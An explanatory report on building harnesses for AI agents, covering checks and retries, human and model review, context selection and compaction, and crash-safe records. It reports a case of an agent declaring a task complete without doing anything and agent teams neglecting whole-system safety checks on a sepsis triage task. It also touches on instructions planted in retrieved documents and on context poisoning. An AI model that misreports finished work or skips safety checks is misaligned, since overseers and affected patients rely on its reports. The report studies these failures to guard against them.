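| Attempts allowed | Accepted results that are correct, all tasks equally hard | Accepted results that are correct, agent always right or always wrong on a task |
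|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 89% |
| No limit | 95% | 80% |

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in practice with unit tests, which are small automatic tests of a program's parts. The model solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and on the hard ones that remained, wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests.

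A retry can do better than this if the agent learns something from the rejection. Jarmak recommends allowing another attempt only when an outside observation, such as a failed test or an error message, has added evidence that the agent did not have before. Even then, a second attempt can break work that was already correct. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) sets out the trade-off. If a share π of the rejected results are really wrong, a retry repairs a fraction R of those and it spoils a fraction D of the correct ones, then retrying helps only when

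π · R > (1 − π) · D

In the example, 16 of the 20 rejected results are wrong and 4 are correct, so retrying them produces a net gain if the share of wrong results it repairs is more than a quarter of the share of correct results it spoils. This is easy to achieve here, but much harder when a check rejects many correct results. Spoiling correct work is a real risk. When Farrag's model reviewers rejected a correct program and proposed a fix, the fix failed its tests or did not run in 29% of cases.

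### Errors that worker and checker share

The figure of 95% also depends on the check passing only 20% of wrong results. A check that makes the same mistakes as the worker passes more. In the mailing example, the agent's code for standardising addresses might treat "12 High St" and "12 High Street" as different places. If the check uses the same code, it will find exactly one marked record per address and pass the file, and the household will get two catalogues. If such shared errors raised the pass rate for wrong results from 20% to 60%, only 86% of accepted results would be correct.

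Model reviewers are prone to this. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer with no outside specification can only compare code with itself, and that two models from one family tend to miss the same things. Iyengar's analysis suggests that different models can also share mistakes. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers convinced at least six of eight model judges. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single judgement made no real difference on these problems, because most judges already accepted the wrong answers. On a set of hard science questions, where judges rejected wrong answers more often, majority voting raised the achievable share of accepted answers that were correct from 57% to 64%.

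Having a different model review the work probably helps a little. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors in total. Two reviews by fresh Opus 4.6 sessions together found 43% of the errors. One Opus 4.6 review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 57%, which still left 65 errors undetected. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52%, and the difference between that and the mixed pair's result could be due to chance, so the gain may come more from using a stronger reviewer than from using a different one. An automatic matcher decided which errors each review had found, and Song could not check the records of the Opus 4.6 reviews against the model's raw output.

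### Tests, model reviewers and people

Executable tests are easy to repeat and give definite results, but they cover only what someone thought to specify. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had passed the strongest public tests available or an existing test suite. A test suite can also become less reliable as the agent improves. Iyengar compared 17 older models and found that 1.5% of the weakest model's wrong programs passed the standard tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o, one of the most capable. Builders therefore need to remeasure a check's error rates when they change the model.

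Model reviewers can catch defects that tests miss. Farrag examined 39 further programs that had passed their tests but turned out to be defective, and a model reviewer had already named the defect in 29 of them. The six models Farrag tested accepted only about 1% of short buggy programs. After Farrag corrected the benchmark's labels, the reviewers rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict. That rose to 5.9% when they also had to explain the verdict and propose a fix, but the fix passed the tests in 93% of reviews that correctly rejected a buggy program.

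These are good results, but the programs were short and each came with a clear requirement. On Song's longer material, GPT-5.4 caught 58% of planted factual errors but only 21% of the places where a required function was missing. Reviewers seem to spot errors more easily than omissions, which is another reason to list the required contents in the conditions of completion.

Reviewers' beliefs about the worker also affect how carefully they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which 30% of drafts contained an error. When reviewers were told the true rate, they looked up at least one figure in every review, and no error reached the client. When they were told the rate was 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs.

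People can judge whether a result meets needs that nobody wrote down, but their time is limited. Gibbs cites data from the software-analytics company Faros in which the number of code changes merged without review rose by 31.3%, probably because reviewers could not keep up. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined changes that agents submitted to popular software projects. Of those with a recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by other agents, though some maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment.

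People who review the work may still accept it too easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably. Giving people a model's review to work from does not necessarily help. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who had such reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

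The design of the review can reduce this overreliance. Jarmak describes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when checking became easier or errors had greater consequences. In an experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca and colleagues made people think before accepting an answer, for example by having them make their own decision first. This reduced overreliance where explanations had not, although participants liked the most effective versions least. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people judging single suggestions, so it is uncertain how well it applies to the result of an agent run lasting hours.

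For the mailing list, the system could pick the 40 households where the match was least certain, show the manager the original records side by side and ask for a decision before revealing the agent's choice. Tests would already have covered the row count and file format, so the manager could spend time on decisions that software cannot settle. A checkbox that asks whether the manager has reviewed the file would achieve little.

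### Work divided among several agents

When several agents share a task, each can complete its own part while nobody checks the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight coders running the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. The manager split the program into eight modules, and the coders could not message one another.

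The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, and 1 and 5 points with the two least affected models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. An operator therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent or from the same team's results on another task.

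Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had a model annotate the records of each run. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data and notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the recommender. The researchers observed the behaviours without controlling them, so even the 84% figure does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

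Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole system and name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and free to edit any file. Averaged over the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with the ordinary team, and naming a safety lead without writing the specification raised it by 26. On the recommender, the combination raised the safety score by 8.5 points, while the lead alone made almost no difference.

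Both tasks required choosing between safety and a business goal, and the study used the single agent's choice as the standard. Part of the gap may therefore reflect different priorities rather than neglected checks, and models from other developers may behave differently. Still, the sepsis result is a practical reason to write completion criteria for the assembled product as well as its parts, and to make one agent responsible for checking those criteria, with permission to change any part that fails.

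## Choosing what the model sees at each step

The written task affects the agent's work only if the harness puts it into the prompt, where it shares space with everything the agent has read since. Context assembly means selecting, ordering and labelling what goes into the context window before each model call. For example, two hours into marking one active customer per household for a catalogue mailing, the agent has run dozens of queries, read the printer's format guide and asked the manager about a block of flats. Most of this is irrelevant to its next decision.

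### Sources and precedence

Assembly starts with a list of the places text can come from. For each one, the builder decides who may write it, how fresh it must be and what it overrides. For the mailing agent, the list might look like this:

| Source | Who may write it | How fresh it must be | What it overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, such as rules on customer data | The operator, through a reviewed change | The approved version at the start of the run | Every other instruction |
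| The task | The manager who delegated it | The latest agreed version | Instructions in memory or superseded messages |
| Tool descriptions | The engineers who maintain the tools | The same version as the installed tool | Older advice on using the tool |
| Current state, such as settled addresses and open questions | Harness code, from stored records | Read again before each call | Any older account of the same facts |
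| Retrieved documents, such as the printer's guide | The document's owner | The version that applies to this job | Memory, on matters of fact |
| Tool results | The tool | Newer than the last change to the data | Older results of the same query |
| Memory from earlier jobs | The agent, with a link to the source | Checked before use | Nothing |

Conflicts over what to do and conflicts over what is true need different rules. If the task mentions 60,000 customers and a query finds 58,214, the correct number is 58,214. But the agent can't treat a query result as permission to edit records. Nor can it take permission from a retrieved document that contains text worded like an instruction, whether the wording is accidental or an attacker planted it.

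Stale text can do more harm than missing text. Jarmak reports a small test by Weng and colleagues, who took 17 coding examples and changed how a helper function has to be called. Two older models wrote incompatible calls in 15 and 13 of the 17 cases when they saw only the outdated code, and in none when they saw only the current code. With no code to look at, they tended to fail without using the obsolete call, which is easier to notice. Jarmak proposes attaching a version to everything the system retrieves and comparing it with the version the agent is working on before the model sees it. If someone refreshes the copy of the customer table at noon, the harness should drop the morning's query results, including cached ones, or rerun the queries.

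### Selecting, ordering and labelling

The harness first includes what the model needs at every step: the standing instructions, the task with its exclusions, and the current state. It then adds the evidence for the decision at hand. Large results are often avoidable. Duke University's *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations* advises asking an agent for a file's column names, row count and first three rows instead of the whole file.

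Removing conflicting statements can matter more than saving space. A language model distributes its attention over the text in its window, and the share that falls on the relevant evidence is

a = e^s / (e^s + Σ e^(s_j))

where s is the attention score of the evidence and the s_j are the scores of everything else. A thousand unrelated words with low scores add little to the sum, while a few near-copies of the evidence can halve its share. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this by hiding a statement such as the secret code for "river" in up to 32,000 tokens of other text. With neutral filler, one model found the code at least 96% of the time. With statements in the same format as the evidence, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the damage came from statements that gave a different code for the same word. The models had at most 3 billion parameters,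 far fewer than the models that run most agents.

Larger models show a weaker form of the effect. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), passages in the same format as the answer lowered a Claude model's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.8 to 22.2) at a fixed length of about 20,000 tokens, while GPT-4.1 still scored 96.7%. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents cut a new base model's scores on factual questions by 30–40%, and that training on such cases reduced the loss to 10%.

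Giving the mailing agent three versions of the rule on what counts as a household is probably more dangerous than giving it a long printer's guide. The harness should pass on only the version the manager approved.

Text that stays the same between calls should come first, and text that changes should come last. Model providers can cache the processing of an unchanged opening, which makes repeated calls cheaper, so most calls should only append the latest result. Putting the current state and the next question at the end also keeps them close to where the model starts writing. Older models used evidence in the middle of a long context less well than evidence near the beginning or end, but builders have to test whether this is still true of the model they use.

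Each item the model sees needs a label with its source and time, such as "customer query, 14:05, copy of 3 December, complete, 812 rows". In a similar example from Cloudflare's developer documentation, each block of an agent's memory has a heading that gives its purpose, how much of its token allowance it has used and whether the agent may write to it.

### A budget for one call

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a context window of 1 million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000, but the model may only work reliably at shorter lengths. To find the reliable length, Jarmak recommends running the same tasks several times with increasing amounts of realistic surrounding material. The working limit then goes below the length at which the most sensitive of the necessary tasks starts to fail.

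Suppose such tests gave the mailing agent a limit of 200,000 tokens. The harness reserves 30,000 for the model's reasoning and reply, and 50,000 for tool results that will arrive before the next trim:

200,000 − 30,000 − 50,000 = 120,000

The agent is about to decide which of 1,000 customers belong to the same households, and the available material comes to 210,000 tokens.

| Item | Available | Sent | Treatment |
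|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 4,000 | 4,000 | Never cut |
| Task | 1,000 | 1,000 | Never cut |
| Current state | 3,000 | 3,000 | Never cut |
| Tool descriptions | 12,000 | 12,000 | Kept |
| 1,000 customer records | 50,000 | 50,000 | Kept |
| Recent messages and calls | 25,000 | 25,000 | Kept |
| Older tool results | 70,000 | 5,000 | Cut first, to one-line descriptions with file locations |
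| Notes from last year's mailing | 10,000 | 2,000 | Cut second, to notes on shared buildings |
| Retrieved documents | 35,000 | 15,000 | Cut third, to the sections on addresses |
| Total | 210,000 | 117,000 | |

The harness should remove older results first because the agent can reopen the files if it needs them. If the total is still too high, the harness should send 500 customer records instead of 1,000, which would free 25,000 tokens without removing any rules.

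The agent may use up its budget before it fills the context window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's standard price as $10 per million input tokens. At that price, a prompt of 117,000 tokens costs $1.17 without caching, so the task's $30 budget would cover at most 25 such calls. The agent therefore has to match most addresses with a script and read only the doubtful records itself.

### Where retrieval goes wrong

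Jarmak separates five reasons an agent may fail to use a fact: the fact is unavailable, the search does not return it, the search ranks it too low, the retrieved part is insufficient, or the model ignores it. Any of these could explain why an agent wrongly treats the flats in a converted house as one household, even though a company document covers the case.

| Failure | What happened | How to recognise it | What to repair |
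|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | Nobody added the document to the searchable store | A search for its exact title finds nothing | The store or its updates |
| Not retrieved | The agent searched for "duplicate customers", but the document uses "delivery points" | It is in the store but missing even from a long list of results | The query or search method |
| Badly placed | It ranked 14th and the harness passed on ten results | It is in the results but not in the prompt | The ranking or the cutoff |
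| Insufficient | The prompt had the rule without its list of exceptions | An expert who sees only the prompt cannot decide either | The size of the retrieved passage |
| Ignored | The prompt had everything and the agent still got it wrong | Repeated runs with and without the passage give the same result | Competing text, position or the model |

Telling retrieval failures apart from other failures requires a log of each query, the index version, the ranked results, the items included in the prompt, and the outcome. A quick first test is to put the right passages into the prompt by hand. If the agent then succeeds, the problem is retrieval. If it still fails, better search will not help.

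The final score alone can mislead a builder about how well retrieval works. Jarmak compared agents using ordinary file tools with agents using a retrieval server on 370 coding tasks. With the server, the results included at least one needed file in 56% of tasks, up from 33%, but the average score rose by only about 0.035. A builder who looked only at the score might have dropped the server, even though much of the loss came after retrieval. An agent can also pass when the search returns nothing useful, if the model can answer without it.

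When the search itself is at fault, the usual repair is to combine keyword search with semantic search, which matches text by meaning. Keyword search finds exact names and error codes, while semantic search can connect "duplicate customers" with "delivery points". Their scores are on different scales, so Jarmak recommends combining ranks. Each result receives

score = Σ 1 / (c + r)

where r is its rank in each list and c is a constant. With c set to 60, a document that ranks first in one list and fifth in the other scores 0.032, twice as much as one that ranks first in a single list. The system should also monitor each search separately. Jarmak once ran literature reviews while the semantic search was down, and nothing in the results revealed it. Repeating nine of the searches for one review found 64 more papers, of which 12 were worth keeping.

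Mistakes early in the search also limit every later step. Jarmak describes Sepidband and colleagues' study of 500 software problems, in which giving the model relevant files improved repairs 15 to 17 times as much as pointing it to more specific locations within those files.

### What long contexts do to current models

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested 18 models and found that performance became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. The newest models have largely overcome this problem when finding information in long text. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding the right item among eight similar ones in texts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100% in texts half as long.

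Agents find it harder to work well with a long history than to find something in it. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' scores on up to 40 coding tasks completed in one session with their scores on the same tasks in fresh sessions. In the single session, the conversation and the agents' own files carried over from task to task. With a 200,000-token window and summaries of older history, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 stayed within one percentage point of their fresh-session scores. With a 1-million-token window, sessions kept up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, and scores fell below the fresh-session scores by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro.

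A very small context window also hurt performance. On personal-assistant tasks, a 32,000-token window forced frequent summaries and lowered success by 2 to 12 points, even on single tasks. Two of the models also wrote more when working through a sequence of tasks, because they had to regenerate what the summaries had discarded.

Average scores understated the damage. GPT-5.4's average coding score was only 0.2 points lower in the 200,000-token sessions than in fresh ones, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points. Someone who delegates a task once would notice the loss of consistency more than the change in the average.

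These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the losses may be smaller now. Training can also help. Froger and colleagues trained a smaller model inside long sessions and reduced its loss on the coding sequences to 6.0 points, compared with 21.9 after training on the same data one task at a time. Better models can therefore do some of the work of managing a long history themselves. But a larger window is a poor reason to stop selecting what a model sees until tests on the actual work show that it can manage that history.

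### Instruction files and the quality of context

Many code repositories contain a file of standing instructions, often called AGENTS.md, which the harness loads into every run. The measured benefit of these files is small or absent. Jarmak reports that Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found that files that coding teams already used did not improve task success and raised the cost of running the model by about 20%, although the agents followed them. Khatri (2026) also found no measurable improvement in 288 runs of two agents on 17 real tasks. The data ruled out only effects larger than roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, so a smaller benefit is still possible.

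What these files usually contain may explain part of this. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined 2,303 files and found architecture descriptions in 68% of them but security guidance in only 14.5%. An agent can learn the architecture by reading the code, but a ban on editing a certain generated directory may appear only in this file. Jarmak recommends comparing the agent with and without the file, and keeping rules that prevent a specific failure. An unchanged score is no reason to delete such a rule, just as it is no reason to remove an approval gate.

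Rules also become outdated as models change. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes guidance that instructions for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5, and that teams should consider removing them if the model does better without them.

Changing the context as a whole has a larger measured effect when the original context is poor. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) tested agents for customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting, built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The study kept the model fixed within each setting and varied the context over 300 conversations of 25 turns each. The poor context had a vague role, weak tool descriptions and little reference material. In the structured context, these were clear and complete, and the hardened context added rules on refusal, escalation, confirmation and untrusted text.

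| Measure | Poor | Structured | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall behaviour, out of 10 | 3.15 | 5.49 | 5.16 |
| Critical failures per conversation | 4.11 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| Fixed context per call, in tokens | 392 | 732 | 1,010 |

Critical failures fell by two-thirds with about 340 extra tokens per call. The further rules in the hardened context did not improve overall behaviour, possibly because they made the agents more cautious. The differences between the structured and hardened contexts are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

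Bousetouane built the tool that generated the test conversations and used it to score both the context and the behaviour. The context score was not part of the behaviour score, but a shared preference among the tool's model judges could have raised both. The paper also reports that individual qualities of the context predicted matching behaviour. For example, the adequacy of the reference material correlated at 0.63 with resistance to making things up. But most of the qualities improved together between the poor and structured contexts, so the correlations cannot show which one improved the behaviour. The study is good evidence that vague instructions and missing material are harmful, but it only weakly supports any particular item on the list.

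### When the window fills

A long task eventually produces more text than the context window or the budget allows. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), one model used an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a coding benchmark. When the text no longer fits, the harness can make room in several ways, each of which loses something different.

| Method | What the model still sees | What it can lose |
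|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary and perhaps some recent messages | Details, reasons and the difference between a decision and a guess |
| Fresh start with a written handoff | The handoff and the files it lists | Rejected alternatives and unwritten knowledge, so it may repeat work |
| Trimming old tool output | The conversation and recent results | Exact values, which may have changed if the agent queries again |
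| Moving results to files | A short description and a location | Nothing permanently, but it has to realise that it needs the file |
| Memory across sessions | A few notes from earlier jobs | The circumstances in which the notes were true |

Compaction usually starts near the token limit or at fixed intervals, regardless of what the agent is doing. *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent compacted its context in March. Codex kept a summary and up to 20,000 tokens of the most recent user messages, and discarded earlier replies, tool results and file contents. A constraint from an older user message would survive only if the summary included it.

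Starting over with a new agent is useful when a run keeps returning to the same misunderstanding. Jarmak's signs of this include the agent proposing an option the user has already rejected and working from an obsolete plan. The new agent receives a specification with the settled requirements and open questions, a separate account of the work so far with the raw evidence, and a next action. Keeping the specification separate from the account helps the new agent tell which statements it must follow and which only describe what happened. Anthropic dropped routine restarts for one model after the model stopped wrapping up its work early, but a restart can still help clear a persistent misunderstanding.

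*CORVUS* (2026) describes trimming the history with sliding windows, which drop the oldest turns, and masking, which leaves out selected tool outputs. A sliding window that doesn't exempt the message stating the task will eventually drop it. Trimming can also remove the agent's own intermediate results. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave models long chains of dependent steps and found that success fell faster with a shortened history than with the full one. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69 with the shortened history, compared with 0.44 with the full one. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

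Saving a command's output to a file and putting a description of it in the prompt preserves the complete output and takes up little space in the prompt. The description should give the command, time, size, location and whether the output is complete. A failed write must produce an error. Jarmak found only practitioners' accounts in favour of this method and no controlled test of its effect on success.

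Memory is useful for preferences and known pitfalls, but it should not be the only place for a rule. OpenAI's *Memories* advises keeping required guidance in AGENTS.md or other checked-in documentation. Files that an agent saves can also act as memory and carry errors into later tasks. In one of Froger and colleagues' sessions, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, and later tasks reused it. Runs with such fixed limits succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had retrieved everything, though the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways.

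Newer harnesses combine several of these methods. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex can carry notes from one context window to the next and keep earlier windows searchable, so the agent can recover a test result that its notes omitted. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature that would become the default for Astra. *Codex CLI v0.153.0* (2026) describes an experimental mode that also shows the model how much space remains and gives it a tool for opening a new window. Anthropic's hosted service stores the session log outside the window and lets the harness reread any part of it. All of these depend on the agent noticing that something is missing, which is difficult when a summary seems complete.

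### How a summary changes the job

Suppose the harness compacts the mailing agent's session after two hours.

| In the session | In the summary |
|---|---|
| The manager's task forbids merging, deleting or editing customer records. | Nothing |
| The agent suggests that customers with the same surname and address are probably one household, and plans to ask. | A household is all customers with the same surname and address. |
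| A query finds 312 addresses with more than one active customer. | There are 312 duplicates to clean up. |

The summary is fluent and roughly describes the work, but an agent that continues from it could delete customers based on its own guess. The prohibition is easy to leave out because nothing so far has involved it. The guess becomes a fact because "probably" and "plans to ask" look like details that can be cut.

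The best way to protect a prohibition is to keep it out of the summarising. The harness stores the task, exclusions and approvals separately and copies them word for word into every new context window. A program can check that they are there before the next model call.

For the rest, the summary needs separate fields for what a person decided, what a tool returned, what the agent assumes and which questions are still open, each with a link to the original event. The household rule would then stay under assumptions until the harness records the manager's answer. The harness can also require that answer before the agent marks any records based on the assumption.

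Losses compound over repeated summaries, as errors do over the steps of a run. If each summary is made only from the previous one and has a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, that detail has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries. Summarising from the original log each time avoids this, but if the log is too long for one call, the harness has to summarise it in parts. Jarmak cites a study by Zhang (2026) which found that memories degrade when a model keeps rewriting them, and recommends keeping the original record unchanged so that the system can rebuild any summary from it.

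The builder can test compaction on records of earlier runs. After compacting a session, the builder asks the model what it must not do, which rules the manager has confirmed and which questions are open, then compares the answers with the log. When a real run fails after compaction, Jarmak suggests checking whether the summary omitted necessary evidence, changed its meaning or buried it among irrelevant details. The builder then changes one rule for writing summaries and reruns the same task several times from the same record. Kang and colleagues (2025) used failures in this way to improve compression for office, app and question-answering agents. They reduced the peak number of tokens by 26–54% while the agents succeeded more often, but they did not test coding agents.

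The model may overlook a prohibition even if it appears in every context window, so the mailing agent should also lack the database permission to delete customers.

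## Keeping a record of the work that survives failures

Compaction can drop a decision from the context window, and a crash removes the whole window. The harness therefore has to keep the state of the work in storage that outlasts any single process, rather than rely on the transcript in the window.

*StateM* (2026) describes a harness for command-line tasks that keeps a record of each run's current stage, earlier stages, check results and links to evidence files. After a restart or a compaction, the agent queries this record instead of working out its position from a long transcript. The record cannot restore unsaved work or reverse an action in the outside world.

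*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared tool interfaces in matched tests and found that durable state and resumable calls improved recovery. These gains were its most stable results across model families.

### Five records

Suppose a company returns faulty parts and asks an agent to invoice the supplier $4,200 for them, under return number R-207. Jarmak gives each fact that recovery depends on its own identifier, so that a new process can look it up without help from the one that failed. For the invoice, the harness needs five kinds of record:

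| Record | What it holds | Its life cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The request, the conditions of completion and any approvals | Accepted, ready, owned, complete. It can also be blocked or waiting on an unknown outcome |
| Ownership | The worker that may act on the task, and a version number that rises with each reassignment | Current, then superseded |
| Attempt | One run at the task, with the version of the data it started from | Created, running, ready for checking, then passed or failed |
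| External effect | One intended change, with the exact request and the response | Planned, sending, then confirmed, refused or unknown |
| Verification | One run of a check, with the versions of the result and the check | Running, then accepted, rejected or indeterminate |

Tasks and attempts need separate records because a crash ends an attempt without ending the task. A retry is a new attempt at the same task. If the system treated the task and the process working on it as one thing, a crash could lose the task, or a restart could create a duplicate task with its own invoice.

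An agent's report that it has finished is only enough to mark an attempt "ready for checking", because the agent writes the report from its context, which may be wrong. Jarmak relates a practitioner's account of an agent that took over from a failed attempt. It inherited a clean workspace and a nearly complete task list, although the first attempt had changed nothing. The new agent ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task complete, also without changing anything. Evidence of completion should therefore come from the system that holds the result. For the invoice, that is the billing service's entry with the amount and the recipient.

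Each run of a check needs its own record because checks can be unreliable too. Jarmak cites a study of 1,960 open-source Java projects in which developers reran 3.2% of builds on the same code, and about two-thirds of those gave a different outcome. If the harness stores only the latest result, work that passed on the fifth try looks the same as work that passed on the first.

The builder also has to decide which store is authoritative for each fact. Otherwise, if a queue lists the invoice as pending and a progress file lists it as sent, a new process has no basis for choosing between them.

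### A crash after the invoice goes out

The hardest moment to recover from comes just after an external effect:

| Time | Event | Invoices at the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The model requests an invoice for $4,200 | 0 |
| 14:00:01 | The harness sends the request to the billing service | 0 |
| 14:00:02 | The billing service creates the invoice and emails it | 1 |
| 14:00:03 | The agent's process dies before storing the confirmation | 1 |
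| 14:05:00 | A new process picks up the task | 1 |

What the new process can do depends on what the old one stored before sending the request:

| Stored before sending | What the new process finds | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A task with no sign of an invoice | It sends a second invoice |
| A record of intent | An effect marked "sending", with no response | It has to find out whether the invoice exists |
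| A record of intent and an idempotency key | The same, plus the key | It resends the request with the same key, and the service returns the first invoice |

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that repeating the request does not repeat its effect. It works whether or not the first request arrived, because the service returns the original result if it has already seen the key and otherwise carries out the request.

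Changing the order of the steps would not solve the problem. If the harness marks the invoice as sent before sending it, a crash in between means the supplier never gets it. If the harness marks it afterwards, a crash in between can lead to the invoice being sent twice. The billing service and the harness keep separate records, so there is always a moment when one record has changed and the other has not.

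But the intent record can narrow the uncertainty. *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes three cases. If no intent record exists, the action never started. If a record exists and the system can show that sending never began, it can safely abandon the action. If sending may have begun, the outcome is unknown, and a timeout or a dead process never counts as evidence that nothing happened. The harness must therefore save the "sending" status before it sends the request.

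The service must record the key as used and carry out the action as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, it could treat the key as unused for two simultaneous requests. It must also keep the key for at least as long as the harness might retry.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured what intent records, keys and a query to the target after a crash contribute. The study replayed 96 recorded model responses through a small agent runtime and injected faults, including crashes between an action and the record of its completion. In 200 cases with a crash or a repeated request, each of three simpler configurations repeated the action 117 times. The full configuration, which combined all three parts, never repeated it.

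Without the query step, the runtime still produced no duplicates, but it could not determine in any of 100 crashes whether the action had happened. A key makes it safe to repeat a request, but the harness still has to check whether the action happened. Without the intent and completion records, the runtime recovered in 200 of 300 cases instead of all 300.

The full configuration handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. On Xu's Windows machine, it added about 91 milliseconds to the median action and 1.3 seconds at the 95th percentile. That delay is small for an agent that sends a few invoices an hour, but large for a system that makes thousands of changes a minute. All the tests ran on single machines against a target Xu had written, so they show how the mechanisms behave, not how often real services fail.

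### When the service accepts no key

Some services offer a conditional change instead of a key. In a follow-up test with lost and delayed responses, Xu's simplest configurations repeated every alert and ticket update. They never repeated a change of case status, because the target accepted that change only if the case still had its old status. A billing service gives similar protection if it refuses a second invoice with the same return number.

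Otherwise, the harness has to query the service. If it finds an invoice for R-207, it records the effect as confirmed. If it finds none, the original request may still be in progress.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone cannot solve this. Suppose a request times out, and compare a case where it never executes with one where it executes after a delay δ. A policy that always completes the job in the first case must resend the request within some time T. If new records take a time λ to appear in queries, then whenever

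δ > T + λ

every query before the resend gives the same answer in both cases. The policy therefore resends in the second case too, and the supplier gets two invoices. Waiting solves this only if the service guarantees a longest processing time Δ. The harness can then wait until Δ + λ after it first sent the request, query again, and resend if there is still no invoice.

Li tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated runs. When an action had succeeded but the response was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. Their duplicate rate was 56% when the original request was still in progress. These results came from runs in which the models were told to do everything exactly once, and most of the duplicate rates rose when that instruction was removed.

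Waiting two minutes prevented nearly all duplicates when the delay was always 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour produced exactly one effect in 84% of runs, and runs took 50 minutes on average. When a harness component attached a key to every write, 94% of runs produced exactly one effect, and runs took 1.5 minutes on average.

Having a way to check sometimes led to more duplicate writes. The strongest models duplicated 28% of writes they could look up reliably, compared with 13% of writes they could not look up. Agents that could not check asked a human operator in 87% of runs, while those that could check trusted an empty answer. A harness should therefore treat an empty answer as "unknown" until the waiting time has passed.

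If the outcome is still unknown after that, a person has to settle it, using the exact request, the time it was sent and the results of each query. *HGC* (2026), a proposal for keeping organisational control over agents from different providers, requires other actions in the affected part of the run to stop while the outcome is unresolved. By default, that is the whole run. An authorised person may allow specific work to continue, but the outcome stays marked as unknown. Repeating the action requires a new authorisation linked to the original. In the invoice example, the agent could probably keep preparing other returns, but it should not report the $4,200 as billed.

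The builder should also check for retries below the model, because many client libraries resend failed requests automatically. When Li added this behaviour, the share of faulted runs with exactly one effect fell from 72% to 50%, because the library had already created the duplicate before the model received any result. Networks can also deliver a request twice and report success. The strongest models produced duplicates in 74% of runs with this fault, because they received no error. Only an idempotency key on the first request can prevent such duplicates, so the harness should attach one to every write that accepts it.

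### Who assigns the key, and what keys miss

When Li added support for keys to every service, agents used them in 98% of faulted runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 resends that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key the first time or changed it when they retried.

Agents that write their own code seem less dependable at this. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied failures that arose without injected faults. Their agents wrote blocks of code that made several changes in simulated shopping, mail and payment apps. When a call failed partway through a block, the earlier calls had already taken effect, and the agent usually rewrote the block and ran it again.

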